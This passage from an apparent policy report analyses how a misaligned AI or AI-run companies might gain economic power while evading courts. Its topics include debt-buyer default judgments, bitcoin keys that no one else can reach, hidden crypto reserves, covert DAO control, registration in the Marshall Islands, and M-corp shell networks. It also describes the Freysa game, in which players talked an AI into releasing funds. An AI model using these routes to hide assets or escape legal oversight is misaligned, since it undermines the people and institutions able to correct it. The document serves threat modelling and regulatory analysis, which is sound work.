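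The Minnesota State Bar Association's *Minnesota Consumer Debt Litigation* (2023) examined whether the debt buyers had proof. Across all consumer debt cases in the state's district courts, 82% ended in default judgments, though that figure may be somewhat inflated because creditors there can settle a case before filing it. Since 2013, Minnesota has required debt buyers to file proof of the debt, and of their right to collect it, before they can win by default. Researchers looked for two of the required items in a random sample of 1,000 debt-buyer cases from 2018 to 2021. The documents were present in 79% of the files, under seal in 12%, and missing in 9%. The researchers reviewed 17 cases without proper proof, and the debt buyer had won 15 of them by default.

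*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in a newer audit in Los Angeles. Trained law students checked 188 debt-buyer cases in which the court had granted default judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect, such as a debt too old to sue on, should have prevented any judgment. In 10%, the court should have awarded less. Another 32% contained errors that the debt buyer should have corrected before judgment. Only 6% of people sued for debt in that court respond, and its staff spend about four minutes on each case. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the court had refused none, although the audit found six that it should have refused.

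Neither study shows that these people owed nothing, since a missing contract may only mean that a bank kept poor records. But a claim with a serious legal defect clearly has a good chance of succeeding if the defendant doesn't appear in court. Defendants also rarely get the judgment reopened later. *Default Justice* (2023) studied cases that three of the largest debt buyers brought in Philadelphia in 2018. It found that 53% ended in default judgments and that defendants successfully reopened fewer than 1%.

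An AI-run company could copy this business, which technology is already making cheaper to run. In *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (The New York Times, 2026), the Stanford law professor David Freeman Engstrom says that debt buyers can now profit from smaller balances because each extra case costs so little. *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2026) reports that one company, LVNV Funding, brought 23% of all debt cases in 2025 in the four states with data, about five times as many cases as it filed in 2019.

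The company would gain money this way but little control. Judgments in Holland's sample of 4,400 Maryland cases averaged a little over $3,000, and fewer than 2% of the defendants had a lawyer. Ellerton has a lawyer and would answer any lawsuit about its waterworks.

Courts can also reverse these results in bulk. Holland reports that Maryland's chief district judge dismissed more than 20,000 debt-buyer cases in about four years, and that an appeals court held judgments void if the collector had no licence. Stricter rules on proof have had a smaller effect. *More Paper in California* (Aneja, Jiménez and colleagues, 2024) studied 1.6 million cases and found that such a law cut the default rate for debt buyers and other third-party collectors by 7 percentage points, relative to cases brought by the original creditors.

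Software can help the courts too. In a study of 66 law students, Worledge and colleagues gave some of them an AI tool that checks each legal requirement and points to the evidence. Those students were 6% more accurate than the others and about 26% faster.

### Buyers who are not innocent

A buyer that knew of the defect gets no protection as a good-faith purchaser. If the fund had learned of the AI's lie before it paid, Ellerton could recover the lease from it. Ellerton should also be able to recover the lease if the fund was another company under the AI's control. A court that discovered this would treat the fund as knowing what the first company knew, and cancelling the sale would not harm an innocent buyer.

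Ellerton could also pursue the money. New York law lets a creditor undo a transfer that a debtor made to keep property out of creditors' reach, and courts treat a payment to an insider as a warning sign. The owner who received the $30 million might have to return it.

However, Ellerton would need evidence, and nominees could hide who controlled the fund. It is also unclear what a fund "knows" if an AI does its buying. An independent fund might happen to use the same AI model as the company that lied. A court would probably treat that fund as innocent unless the two copies of the model had exchanged information, and Ellerton might never see the records that would prove they had.

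Once an honest buyer owns the lease, later buyers can generally rely on that buyer's title, even if they have heard about the lie. Lawyers call this the shelter principle. Without it, the fund might be unable to sell its lease once the lie became public. But the company that lied cannot gain the fund's protection by buying the lease back.

The rules on good-faith purchase therefore protect an AI that buys honestly more than one that cheats. The company that deceived Ellerton got cash that it might have to return, while the fund got the secure lease. If an AI-run company instead bought 300 water leases from their existing holders at market prices, it would itself be a good-faith purchaser, protected against earlier frauds it didn't know about. Its plans for the water would not normally affect its good faith.

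Colonial treaties also gained force as they passed from a collector to a company and then to a state. Each new holder was more powerful than the last, and further from the people who had signed. Lister's note about cheating shows that Britain, for one, was not an innocent buyer and would have failed a test of good faith, but the chiefs had no court that could apply that test.

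## Can blockchain assets be held beyond the reach of courts?

Some blockchain assets can be held beyond the reach of courts. An AI could hold bitcoin that nobody can move without a secret number called a private key. But it could not hold land, electricity or computer chips that way, and to exchange its bitcoin for any of these it would have to deal with people and companies that courts can reach.

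### Control without a bank

When Maria pays for her boiler by bank transfer, the bank changes the balances in its own records. It knows who she is, and a court can order it to freeze her account. Bitcoin has no bank; thousands of computers keep copies of a shared record, the blockchain, which shows how much bitcoin each address holds. Anyone can read the record, but an address is a string of characters with no name attached.

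To spend bitcoin from her address, Maria needs its private key. Her software uses the key to sign a payment instruction, and the other computers can check the signature without learning the key. If the signature is valid and the address holds enough bitcoin, the computers add the payment to the record without checking who signed it or whether the signer was human.

Control therefore depends entirely on the key. If Maria loses it, no help desk can restore her access. If a thief copies it, the thief can spend the bitcoin and no bank can reverse the payment. A court might well rule that the bitcoin still belongs to Maria, but it would have to find the thief before the ruling could help her.

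### Contracts that perform themselves

A smart contract is a program, stored on a blockchain, that moves assets automatically when its conditions are met. Most of the best-known ones run on Ethereum, a network whose currency is ether.

Suppose Maria wants to borrow from a lending program. She sends ether worth $2,000 to the program's address as security, and the program releases $1,000 in digital dollars. If she repays the loan with interest, she gets her ether back. If the price of ether falls until her security is worth only $1,200, the program lets anyone repay her debt and take ether from her deposit at a small discount in return, without a lawsuit or a bailiff.

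An AI that relied on such programs would need much less help from courts, but only for assets on the blockchain. A smart contract can't deliver a boiler or evict a tenant. It also pays out immediately even if its programmer made a mistake, and whoever lost money then has to sue to get it back.

### Software with its own key

Signing a payment is a calculation, so software can do it as easily as Maria can. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents on blockchains, defines an agent partly by the keys it controls. An ordinary Ethereum account has a single key, so if Maria gives it to an agent, the agent can spend everything in the account. Newer accounts are smart contracts that can limit the agent's spending or make its permission expire. Only 2 of the 13 technical standards that Xia and colleagues found for AI agents were final, although developers often use drafts.

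An AI agent with the key to an account has sole control only if no human can get at the key. If a person keeps a copy, either of them can empty the account. Sole control is hard to arrange because whoever runs a server can usually read what is on it. Some processors have a sealed area meant to hide a key even from the server's owner. But the owner can still turn the server off, and if there is no other copy of the key, nobody can ever spend the money.

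Truth Terminal, the best-known AI with a cryptocurrency fortune, had little independence. Andy Ayrey, a New Zealander, set up the chatbot in 2024 and gave it an account on the social network X. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin that July. In October, somebody launched a joke cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, based on the chatbot's odd posts, and people sent Truth Terminal some of it. The chatbot promoted the coin, the price rose, and the chatbot's holdings were soon worth millions of dollars on paper. But Ayrey ran the software, reviewed its posts and controlled the wallet, so he decided what happened to the money.

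Xia and colleagues cite an estimate that blockchain-based AI agents had a combined market value of $8.6 billion in December 2024. That figure appears to reflect the price of tokens people trade in connection with the agents, so it is a poor measure of how much the agents themselves could spend.

### Is a digital asset property?

English law traditionally recognised two kinds of personal property. A "thing in possession" is a physical object, such as a boiler. A "thing in action" is a right that its owner can enforce only by suing, such as a debt. Bitcoin is neither, because it isn't physical and nobody owes it to anyone. English judges had begun to treat it as property, notably in *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), but its status could still be disputed because it fit neither category.

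The UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2025) closed that gap by providing that a thing can be property even if it falls into neither category. The Act covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and took effect on 2 December 2025. The Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* explains that the Act closely follows the recommendations of the Commission, the government's law reform adviser.

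The Act leaves judges to decide whether bitcoin or any other digital asset is property. Judges traditionally ask, among other things, whether people can identify the asset, transfer it and keep others from using it, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2026). If an asset qualifies, its owner can seek remedies for theft.

A company run by an AI would benefit from this as much as Maria would, because it could sue a hacker who took its bitcoin. But the company's creditors would benefit too, since they could ask a court to make it hand the bitcoin over. An AI that kept its own key, with no person or company behind it, would gain nothing from the Act, because software cannot own property.

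### Groups that run on code

The members of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) usually hold tokens that let them vote, and smart contracts can carry out the decision, for example by paying a programmer from the group's funds. Many founders don't register a company, and some have hoped this would leave nobody to sue.

American courts have not accepted that a DAO is beyond their reach. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a federal regulator, sued Ooki DAO for running an unregistered trading platform. It delivered the legal papers through the help chat box and online forum on the DAO's website. A federal judge in California ruled that this was sufficient and that the DAO could be sued as an unincorporated association. Nobody came to court to defend the DAO, and in 2023 the CFTC won a default judgment for $643,542 and an order to take down the website.

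The members may be liable as well. In most American states, people who carry on a business together for profit form a general partnership, even if they never meant to, and each partner is liable for its debts. Customers who lost money in a hack relied on this rule when they sued the same group under its earlier name, bZx DAO. In 2023 another federal judge in California let the case go ahead against holders of its voting tokens.

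In 2024 a third California judge reached a similar conclusion about Lido DAO, which runs a service for earning income on ether. The judge held that Andrew Samuels, who had lost money on Lido's tokens, had plausibly described a partnership in which three large investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, were partners. He dismissed the claim against a fourth investor because Samuels hadn't shown that it helped run the business. Both partnership rulings came early in the cases, so the judges assumed that the claimants' facts were true and did not decide whether anyone owed money.

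A misaligned AI that bought up a DAO's voting tokens could therefore leave the human members liable for its decisions. They would have a strong reason to object or sell their tokens.

Some legislatures offer members a way to avoid this liability. Since 2021, Wyoming has let a DAO register as an LLC whose members share its management with smart contracts. If the DAO approves no proposals and takes no action for a year, it must dissolve. In 2024, Wyoming added a legal form for nonprofit associations with at least 100 members. These associations can do business but generally cannot distribute profits to their members. The Marshall Islands passed a law for DAO companies in 2022.

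A DAO that registers under these laws can own land and go to court in its own name. The software still isn't a member, but votes are cast with cryptographic keys, and the registry cannot tell whether a human cast them. An AI with enough tokens might therefore control a registered company without appearing in its records. Wyoming's 100-member rule offers some protection, because finding 100 legal persons willing to join is much harder than creating 100 addresses.

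### Code that nobody owns

In *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024), the Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, ruled that one kind of blockchain program can't be owned by anyone. The case concerned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides where money came from by pooling deposits from many users and letting each withdraw the same amount to a different address. Some people used it for privacy, and North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen funds.

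In 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, relying mainly on a 1977 statute that lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. Six users sued, arguing that Tornado Cash's programs were not property.

The developers could originally change the programs that held the pools. In 2020 they permanently gave up this power in a procedure with more than 1,100 participants. At least twenty programs could no longer be changed, removed or switched off by anyone, including the developers.

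The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the users. It reasoned that property must be capable of being owned, and that nobody could own these programs because nobody could control them or stop others from using them. The court rejected the Treasury's argument that the programs were contracts, because a contract needs at least two parties and a user who deposited ether in a pool was dealing only with software. The trial judge had compared the pools to a vending machine, but a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. The court also rejected the argument that the programs were services, because a service involves human effort and these were only tools.

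The sanctions had not stopped the programs, and the hackers could still withdraw their funds. The judges acknowledged the danger of technology that nobody can control, but said that changing the statute was up to Congress. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

*Van Loon* would give an AI only limited protection. The ruling interprets one group of sanctions laws, which Congress can amend. It covers only programs that nobody can alter, and many smart contracts are still under someone's control. It also applies to the code and not to the people who use it, so a government can still pursue them. An AI that locked its savings into an unalterable program would also be unable to fix any mistake it later found in the program's rules.

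### Issuers that can freeze tokens

For everyday business, an AI would probably prefer stablecoins to bitcoin. A stablecoin is a token that a company promises to keep at a steady value, usually one dollar. The two largest are USDT, from Tether, and USDC, from Circle. Each company keeps a blacklist in its token's smart contract. Once an address is on Tether's list, for example, the USDT there cannot be sent.

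Tether uses this power often. In April 2026, it announced that it had frozen $344 million at two addresses after receiving information from American authorities (Tether, 2026). It had frozen more than $4.4 billion in total by then, according to The Defiant's *Tether Freezes $344M USDT in Coordination With U.S. Law Enforcement*. By November the total had passed $7 billion, and Tether was working with more than 360 agencies in 73 countries, as 채 (2026) reported in the Korean article *AI 쓴 사기 조직, 수익성 4.5배…체이널리시스·트론·테더 DCTF 가동*.

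Much of that increase came from one theft. On 29 October 2026, hackers took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Tether said it froze about $1.57 billion within hours, and Circle froze more than $800 million. *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026) lists these and several smaller freezes. *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) notes that some reports put Tether's share at only $975 million.

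The freezes stopped roughly half the money. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers and said they were converting the stolen money mainly into ether, which has no issuer to freeze it. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the analytics firm Elliptic counted about 12,000 wallets and 40,000 transactions, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Elliptic's co-founder thought this was ordinary automation with human oversight, not the work of an AI agent. Estimates of Binance's permanent losses range from $3 billion to $4 billion.

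An AI that expected a freeze could avoid stablecoins from the start. But one that had earned its USDT honestly might not face a freeze, because Tether says it freezes funds in response to sanctions evasion, criminal networks and other illicit activity, which would not include buying flats. Unless a government asked Tether to act on some new ground, the power to freeze would not stop an AI from gradually and lawfully getting richer.

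### Can anyone freeze ether?

Even ether can sometimes be frozen. Arbitrum, a faster network built on top of Ethereum, has a Security Council that can make emergency changes. Daodu reports that after the Binance theft, the council froze 8,425 ether, worth about $19 million.

The people who run Ethereum itself have also undone a theft. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in an investment fund called The DAO and took about 3.6 million ether. After weeks of argument, most of the network switched to new software that moved the ether to a program from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused and kept the old record, now known as Ethereum Classic.

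The computers that run a blockchain belong to people, who can agree to run different software. The people running Ethereum did this in 2016 to recover investors' money. No court ordered them to, and it would be hard to repeat for an ordinary debt. But they might do it again if they agreed that an AI was using its ether to take control of their society.

### Exchanges, hosts and developers

Most people turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money through an exchange. In most large economies, exchanges must identify their customers and can be ordered to freeze an account. An AI would need a company or a willing human to pass the identity check. A thief also has to hide where the money came from, which is expensive. A researcher who tracks North Korean hackers told Greig that the Binance thieves' usual method is to hand stolen funds to Chinese launderers immediately, for a lump sum or a percentage.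 An AI with lawfully earned bitcoin could skip the laundering.

Governments also ask businesses to refuse money linked to crime. After the Binance theft, the FBI published a list of addresses and urged exchanges, lending services and the operators of the network's computers to block them, as Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Several platforms replied that they were decentralised and could not block anyone.

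An AI with its own key also needs a computer to run on. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own server and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They suggest that if it then caused harm, a court could seize its operating capital or "arrest" its software, much as courts arrest ships without first finding the owner.

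The comparison with ships is weaker than it looks, because a ship is in one place and has to dock somewhere, while a program can have copies in several countries. A court also cannot sell the AI's bitcoin without the key. Citing research that Anthropic published in October 2026, Blycha and colleagues warn that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. Shutting down one server would then achieve little, although every copy would still run on hardware that somebody owns.

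Governments have prosecuted developers too. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, one of the developers of Tornado Cash, to 64 months in prison for money laundering. In 2025 a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the two more serious charges. Such cases may discourage people from writing similar programs, but they don't stop existing programs that nobody can switch off.

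A court might instead order developers to change the software. In 2023 the English Court of Appeal thought it arguable that bitcoin developers owed a duty to owners who had lost their keys, and that this duty might require the developers to write new code. The claimant, a company linked to Craig Wright, dropped the case after another judge rejected Wright's claim to have invented bitcoin, so no court has decided the point.

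### People who hold keys

A court can order anyone who has the key to hand it over, and can jail them if they refuse. Investigators can also find keys themselves. In 2022 American agents seized about 94,000 bitcoin, then worth $3.6 billion, that had been stolen from the exchange Bitfinex, after they found the private keys in a file in a suspect's online storage. In October 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had taken custody of 127,271 bitcoin, worth about $15 billion, in a case against the alleged head of a fraud network.

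Bitcoin has no issuer, so these seizures depended on getting control of the keys. The safety of an AI's bitcoin therefore depends on how well the AI can hide its keys. The threat of prison would not make the AI hand over a key, but it would probably persuade any human who kept a backup. A person can memorise a key and refuse to reveal it, whereas software has to store the key somewhere. An investigator who obtained the right computer might be able to copy the key, unless it was inside a sealed processor.

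### What the AI would give up

Courts will not protect an asset that they cannot seize. If a hacker stole Maria's bitcoin, she could sue, and an exchange that received the coins might have to return them. An AI that controlled bitcoin only through its own key could not sue, and if nobody owned the bitcoin, neither could anyone else. It is doubtful that the hacker would even have committed theft, which normally means taking something that belongs to another person.

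This matters because people can trick AI systems. In November 2024, anonymous developers gave an AI called Freysa control of a pot of ether and told it never to release the money. Members of the public paid a fee for each attempt to persuade it to do so. The 482nd message succeeded, and the sender received about $47,000. Freysa was a game whose rules allowed this. Today's systems are much harder to fool but not immune, and an AI that lost its savings to a similar message outside a game would have no legal way to recover them.

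The AI could get a court's protection by putting its bitcoin in a company, but the company would then be subject to court orders. If the AI kept the only copy of the key, it could refuse to transfer the bitcoin, but a court could still have the company's land and bank accounts seized.

### Which holdings could matter for control?

Land, electricity and chips matter most, and they all exist outside the blockchain. A digital token for Maria's flat would not secure the flat itself, nor would a token for Ellerton's lease secure the waterworks. A smart contract that pays an electricity bill automatically cannot stop the supplier from cutting off the power.

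Bitcoin and ether are more useful as a reserve. An AI whose companies had lost their bank accounts could still use cryptocurrency to rent computers or pay people willing to accept it, and it might find many such people. The hackers who robbed Binance seem to have kept billions of dollars despite the efforts of the FBI and much of the industry, but they had a government that could shelter them and use the money. An AI would need to find its own shelter or keep its plans secret.

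Votes in a DAO could give their holder power out of proportion to their price. If many businesses came to borrow through the lending program that Maria used, and its token holders could change its rules, an AI with a majority of the tokens could decide how much security borrowers must provide or spend the DAO's funds. The smart contracts would carry out its decisions without a court's help. This would give the AI real power over other people's credit, but users could move to a rival program, and courts could pursue the human members as partners.

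A misaligned AI would therefore probably want both kinds of asset. Companies could hold its land and power stations, and courts would protect that property as long as the AI stayed within the law. A hidden reserve of bitcoin would let it keep operating if a court ruled against the companies, but would not let it recover the land.

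## Could it choose favourable jurisdictions and enforce its claims elsewhere?

An AI-run company could register in a country with lenient rules and do business almost anywhere else. It could also win an arbitration claim in one country and enforce the award in another, because most countries have agreed to enforce each other's awards. But both routes usually end in a local court, which for Ellerton's reservoir would be in New York, wherever the company that leases it is registered.

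### Why other countries recognise a foreign company

Suppose the company that leased Ellerton's waterworks is registered in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people that sells company registrations to foreigners. If a New York court had to decide who could sign for the company, it would normally apply Marshall Islands law. This follows from the internal affairs rule, under which the law of the place where a company was formed governs relations between the company, its owners and its managers. Without the rule, courts in different states might disagree about who a company's directors were.

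LoPucki argues that the rule covers much more than disputes between shareholders. In practice, the law of the place where a company is formed also determines whether a human must control it and how much it must disclose about who is behind it. Only that jurisdiction can dissolve the company. If a company were formed elsewhere, New York could seize its property in New York, but the company would still exist.

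The European Union gives companies the right to set up in any member state (freedom of establishment). In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple had formed a company in Britain, then a member state, and so avoided Denmark's minimum capital requirement. The company did no business in Britain, and Denmark refused to register a Danish branch. The European Court of Justice ruled against Denmark but left member states free to act against fraud.

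Companies from outside the EU have this right only if a treaty gives it to them. Several European countries otherwise apply the "real seat" rule, under which a company must register where its head office is. After Britain left the EU, a Munich court applied the rule to a British company run from Germany and declined to treat it as one. The court would probably treat a Marshall Islands company run from Munich the same way. The head office is harder to locate if a program on rented servers in four countries makes the decisions. LoPucki thought such a company could avoid the problem by moving its registration to an EU country.

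### Moving the registration

A company can move its registration without moving any property or staff. LoPucki describes four methods. The company can sell everything it owns to a new company in the destination and then dissolve itself, or it can merge into the new company. Where both countries allow it, the company can convert, continuing as the same company under the new country's law. Finally, Delaware and Nevada let a company from outside the United States register with them while it continues to exist under its original law. The company can later give up either registration if that government turns hostile.

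Six of the eight foreign jurisdictions LoPucki studied allowed companies to move both in and out by at least one method. The other two, China and Japan, allowed none. LoPucki treats this mobility as the main obstacle to regulation, because rules against software-controlled companies would not work until nearly every jurisdiction adopted them.

But registering elsewhere would not free a company from rules about local property. If New York barred companies without a human controller from leasing public waterworks, the bar would apply to Ellerton's tenant wherever it was registered.

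Moving is also a poor way to escape debts. A company that converts into a Delaware corporation is legally the same company, so it still owes its debts. A company that sells its assets to a sister company for too little gives its creditors grounds to ask a court to undo the sale. The EU has tightened its rules since LoPucki wrote. Under a 2019 directive, the authorities must block a company's move to another member state if they find that the move has an abusive, fraudulent or criminal purpose.

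### How a claim crosses a border

The parties to a contract can usually choose which country's law governs it. New York lets businesses with no connection to the state choose its law for most contracts worth at least $250,000. An AI could therefore look for a law that tends to uphold hard bargains, such as Singapore's.

A court can still refuse to apply a foreign law that offends the basic principles of its own legal order, under the public policy exception. Some local rules also apply whatever the contract provides. A choice of Singapore law would do little for the company in Ellerton, because New York law would govern what a New York town has the power to sign and who has title to New York land.

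An arbitration clause sends disputes to one or more private judges, whose decision is called an award. The parties also choose a seat, the place whose courts supervise the arbitration and can annul the award. More than 170 countries, including the Marshall Islands, have joined the 1958 New York Convention, under which their courts enforce awards made abroad.

A court asked to enforce an arbitration award cannot refuse just because the arbitrator misread the contract or awarded too much. It can refuse if the parties never validly agreed to arbitrate, if the loser had no proper notice, or if a court at the seat of the arbitration has annulled the award. It can also refuse on grounds of public policy, but judges read this exception narrowly. In *Parsons & Whittemore* (1974), an American appeals court limited it to violations of a country's "most basic notions of morality and justice". A 40-year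 lease on harsh terms would probably not violate those notions.

Court judgments are harder to enforce abroad than arbitral awards. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 was meant to do for judgments what the New York Convention did for awards, but far fewer countries have joined. It took effect in the EU in 2023 and in Britain in July 2025. The United States had signed but not ratified it by late 2025. A judgment qualifies only if the case had a suitable connection with the country where it was decided, for example because the defendant lived there. Courts elsewhere can still refuse to enforce it because of fraud, lack of notice, or a result "manifestly incompatible" with their country's public policy.

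The Hague Convention also has two limits that would matter to an AI. It covers a judgment about who owns land only if the judgment comes from the country where the land is, so a friendly court in a small country could not use the Convention to give an AI land abroad. It also does not cover rulings on whether a company validly exists or must dissolve.

Arbitration is the more promising route, because it can produce an enormous award that courts in many countries will enforce. Malaysia and Nigeria have both recently had to defeat such an award in court.

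### The Sultan of Sulu's heirs against Malaysia

Malaysia's case began with a colonial treaty of 1878, in which the Sultan of Sulu granted rights over part of Borneo to two European explorers, Alfred Dent and Gustav von Overbeck, in return for annual payments to him and his heirs. According to Global Arbitration News' *The Paris Court of Appeal annuls USD 14.92 billion award against Malaysia* (2026), the rights then passed to the British North Borneo Company and later to Britain, and the territory became the Malaysian state of Sabah in 1963. Malaysia kept making the payments until 2013.

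According to the Government of Malaysia's *Timeline*, the payments began at 5,000 ringgit a year and rose by 300 in 1903, to a total worth only a little over $1,000 at recent exchange rates. Malaysia stopped paying after supporters of a self-proclaimed sultan invaded Sabah, with 78 casualties. Its attorney general offered in 2019 to resume payments, but the government now says he had no authority to do so.

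By then, eight Filipinos who described themselves as the sultan's heirs had started an arbitration in Madrid, where a court appointed Gonzalo Stampa as sole arbitrator. In June 2021 the court cancelled his appointment because the heirs had not properly notified Malaysia. Stampa moved the arbitration to Paris, and in February 2022 he ordered Malaysia to pay $14.92 billion. According to the Government of Malaysia, the litigation funder Therium had reportedly put more than $20 million into the claim.

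The heirs soon tried to use the award to seize Malaysian assets. In July 2022, bailiffs in Luxembourg seized two subsidiaries of Petronas, Malaysia's state oil company. The Vibes' *Petronas subsidiaries in Luxembourg seized over Sulu sultanate claims* (2022) put their reported value at $2 billion. That same week, a French judge suspended enforcement of the award in France, but the suspension did not bind other countries. A Luxembourg court lifted the seizure in January 2023, and bailiffs seized the two companies again the next month. The heirs' lawyer, Paul Cohen, said the court had objected only to a minor point, which the heirs had since corrected (Free Malaysia Today's *Petronas’ Luxembourg units seized again in RM66bil arbitration dispute* (2023)). DW reported that in March 2023 bailiffs tried to enforce a seizure order on three Malaysian government properties in Paris, but embassy officials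 turned them away.

Malaysia won because of the wording of the deed's clause on disputes. The clause sent any disagreement to the British consul general in the region, a post that no longer exists. The heirs argued that the clause only named someone to choose or act as arbitrator, so a court could find a replacement. In June 2023 the Paris Court of Appeal held that the parties had agreed to arbitrate only before that official and would need a new agreement to arbitrate before anyone else. France's highest civil court upheld the decision in November 2024, and in December 2025 the Court of Appeal annulled the whole award, six and a half years after the arbitration began.

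A Dutch appeal court refused to enforce the award in 2023. Spanish courts convicted Stampa of contempt for ignoring the order to stop, and sentenced him to six months in prison. The heirs also brought a claim against Spain, arguing that a treaty protected their legal fees and their interest in the award as investments. A tribunal dismissed that claim in November 2025 as manifestly without legal merit.

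The French court ruled for Malaysia because the arbitration clause required a particular arbitrator who was no longer available. It did not hold that the deed was too old, or that $14.92 billion was an absurd award for missed payments of about $1,000 a year. The law firm Proskauer's *End of the Sultan of Sulu Saga* reads the decision more broadly, as confirming that century-old colonial agreements are probably inapplicable. If the clause had let a court appoint any arbitrator, Malaysia would have needed a different defence. Modern commercial contracts usually provide a way to replace an unavailable arbitrator, so an AI's contracts would be unlikely to have this defect.

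### P&ID against Nigeria

Process & Industrial Developments (P&ID), a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, signed a 20-year gas contract with Nigeria's petroleum ministry in January 2010. Nigeria was to supply raw gas. P&ID would build a plant to process it, return most of the gas for power stations, and keep the valuable liquids. Nigeria never supplied any gas, and P&ID never built the plant.

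P&ID began arbitration against Nigeria in 2012, with London as the seat. The arbitrators, one of them a former judge of Britain's highest court, found that Nigeria had breached the contract. In January 2017 a majority awarded P&ID $6.6 billion for lost profits, plus interest at 7%, or more than $1 million a day. By 2023 the debt had passed $11 billion, about a third of Nigeria's foreign currency reserves.

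P&ID went to court in Britain and the United States to enforce the award. In August 2019 an English judge allowed enforcement, which put Nigeria's commercial property abroad at risk of seizure. Nigeria won a pause in enforcement while it appealed, on condition that it put up $200 million as security.

Nigeria had 28 days to challenge the award in England and missed the deadline by almost three years. In 2020 another judge let the challenge go ahead anyway because there was strong evidence of fraud, some of it from bank records that Nigeria had obtained through American courts.

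The trial took place in 2023, and that October, eleven years after the arbitration began, Mr Justice Robin Knowles ruled for Nigeria. He found that P&ID had bribed a lawyer at the petroleum ministry when the contract was made, and had kept paying her during the arbitration to keep the bribery secret. It had also relied on a witness statement it knew was false, and had kept and used Nigeria's confidential legal documents. English law allows a court to set aside an award obtained by fraud or in a way contrary to public policy, and Knowles concluded that P&ID's was such an award.

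The public policy exception worked here, but Knowles remarked that the case could easily have gone the other way and that Nigeria had needed enormous resources to win it. Three experienced arbitrators had not discovered the bribes, and Ellerton could not have paid to search bank records on two continents.

Both awards also failed for reasons a careful claimant could avoid. The heirs had no valid arbitration clause, and P&ID had paid bribes and misled the arbitrators. If an AI-run company had a valid clause and acted honestly, the reasoning in these cases would not help the state that owed it money. The state might still refuse to pay. The company generally could not seize the state's embassies or military property, but it might be able to seize its oil cargoes and commercial companies.

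### Thousands of companies in the Marshall Islands

In December 2026, Erik Hoel of Bicameral Labs and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute described how AI-run companies might use these rules together. Markovic (2026) summarises their scenario in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*. Thousands of AI-controlled companies, which Hoel and Aguirre call machine corporations or M-corps, register in the Marshall Islands, where the law already allows DAOs to form companies. They do business in the United States or the EU. When a regulator pursues one of them, the group immediately files court challenges, moves whatever assets it can to sister companies, and forms new companies to hold those assets.

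Yampolskiy imagined something similar in 2018, a "suicidal corporation" that would carry out a task for the company that created it and then cease to exist, taking the legal responsibility with it. Hoel and Aguirre add that such corporations could be numerous and fast. They also point out that an M-corp which breaks the law risks only a fine or dissolution, while the managers of an ordinary company also risk prison. An M-corp can therefore break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine.

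This is a thought experiment, and nobody has reported such a network. Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have an identifiable human with real control, but they acknowledge that they have not worked out how far one country could restrict companies formed in another.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that AI-run companies already have an off-switch, because governments can dissolve the companies they create. But the power to dissolve a Marshall Islands company lies with the Marshall Islands government, so an American regulator would need that government's help before the company moved its registration elsewhere. The regulator would have a good chance of getting it, since the Marshall Islands relies on the United States for its defence and much of its budget, and a firm based in Virginia administers its company registry. A larger or less friendly country might refuse.

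Dissolving thousands of companies would also take time, and they could move their money in the meantime. Whether the scenario would work therefore depends largely on what courts could do where the companies trade.

### Freezing the assets

A court can freeze a defendant's assets before it decides the case, without warning the defendant. A bank that receives the order must stop payments from the account. English courts can make orders covering assets anywhere in the world. They can also freeze the assets of a sister company that has done nothing wrong, if there is good reason to think the assets really belong to the defendant.

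American federal courts have less freedom in private disputes. The US Supreme Court held in *Grupo Mexicano* (1999) that they generally cannot freeze a defendant's unrelated assets just to keep money available in case the claimant wins damages. Regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission have wider powers. Freezing orders fall outside the Hague Convention, so a regulator may have to ask for a separate order in each country.

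The English courts have already dealt with a large network of companies. In 2009 BTA Bank of Kazakhstan sued its former chairman, Mukhtar Ablyazov, alleging that he had taken billions of dollars from it. The court froze his assets and later appointed receivers (independent managers) to take charge of hundreds of companies it suspected him of controlling. In 2012 it sentenced him to 22 months in prison for contempt, largely for concealing assets, but he had fled. The bank won judgments for more than $4 billion and then spent years trying to collect.

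Ablyazov's case suggests that a court can act against hundreds of companies at once but may recover only part of the money. An AI could not be jailed for contempt. It could also form companies faster than Ablyazov's lawyers did, and move cryptocurrency before any bank received an order. But receivers could take over a company's land or bank accounts without the AI's cooperation by dismissing the nominee directors and dealing with the bank and the land registry themselves.

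### Treating the companies as one business

A regulator's task would be easier if it could hold every company in the group liable for what one of them did. Courts usually treat each company as a separate person, but they make exceptions. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian was injured by a New York taxi that belonged to one of ten companies, each with only one or two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court accepted that if the ten companies were really parts of a larger business, the victim could sue that business, though this alone would not make the owner personally liable.

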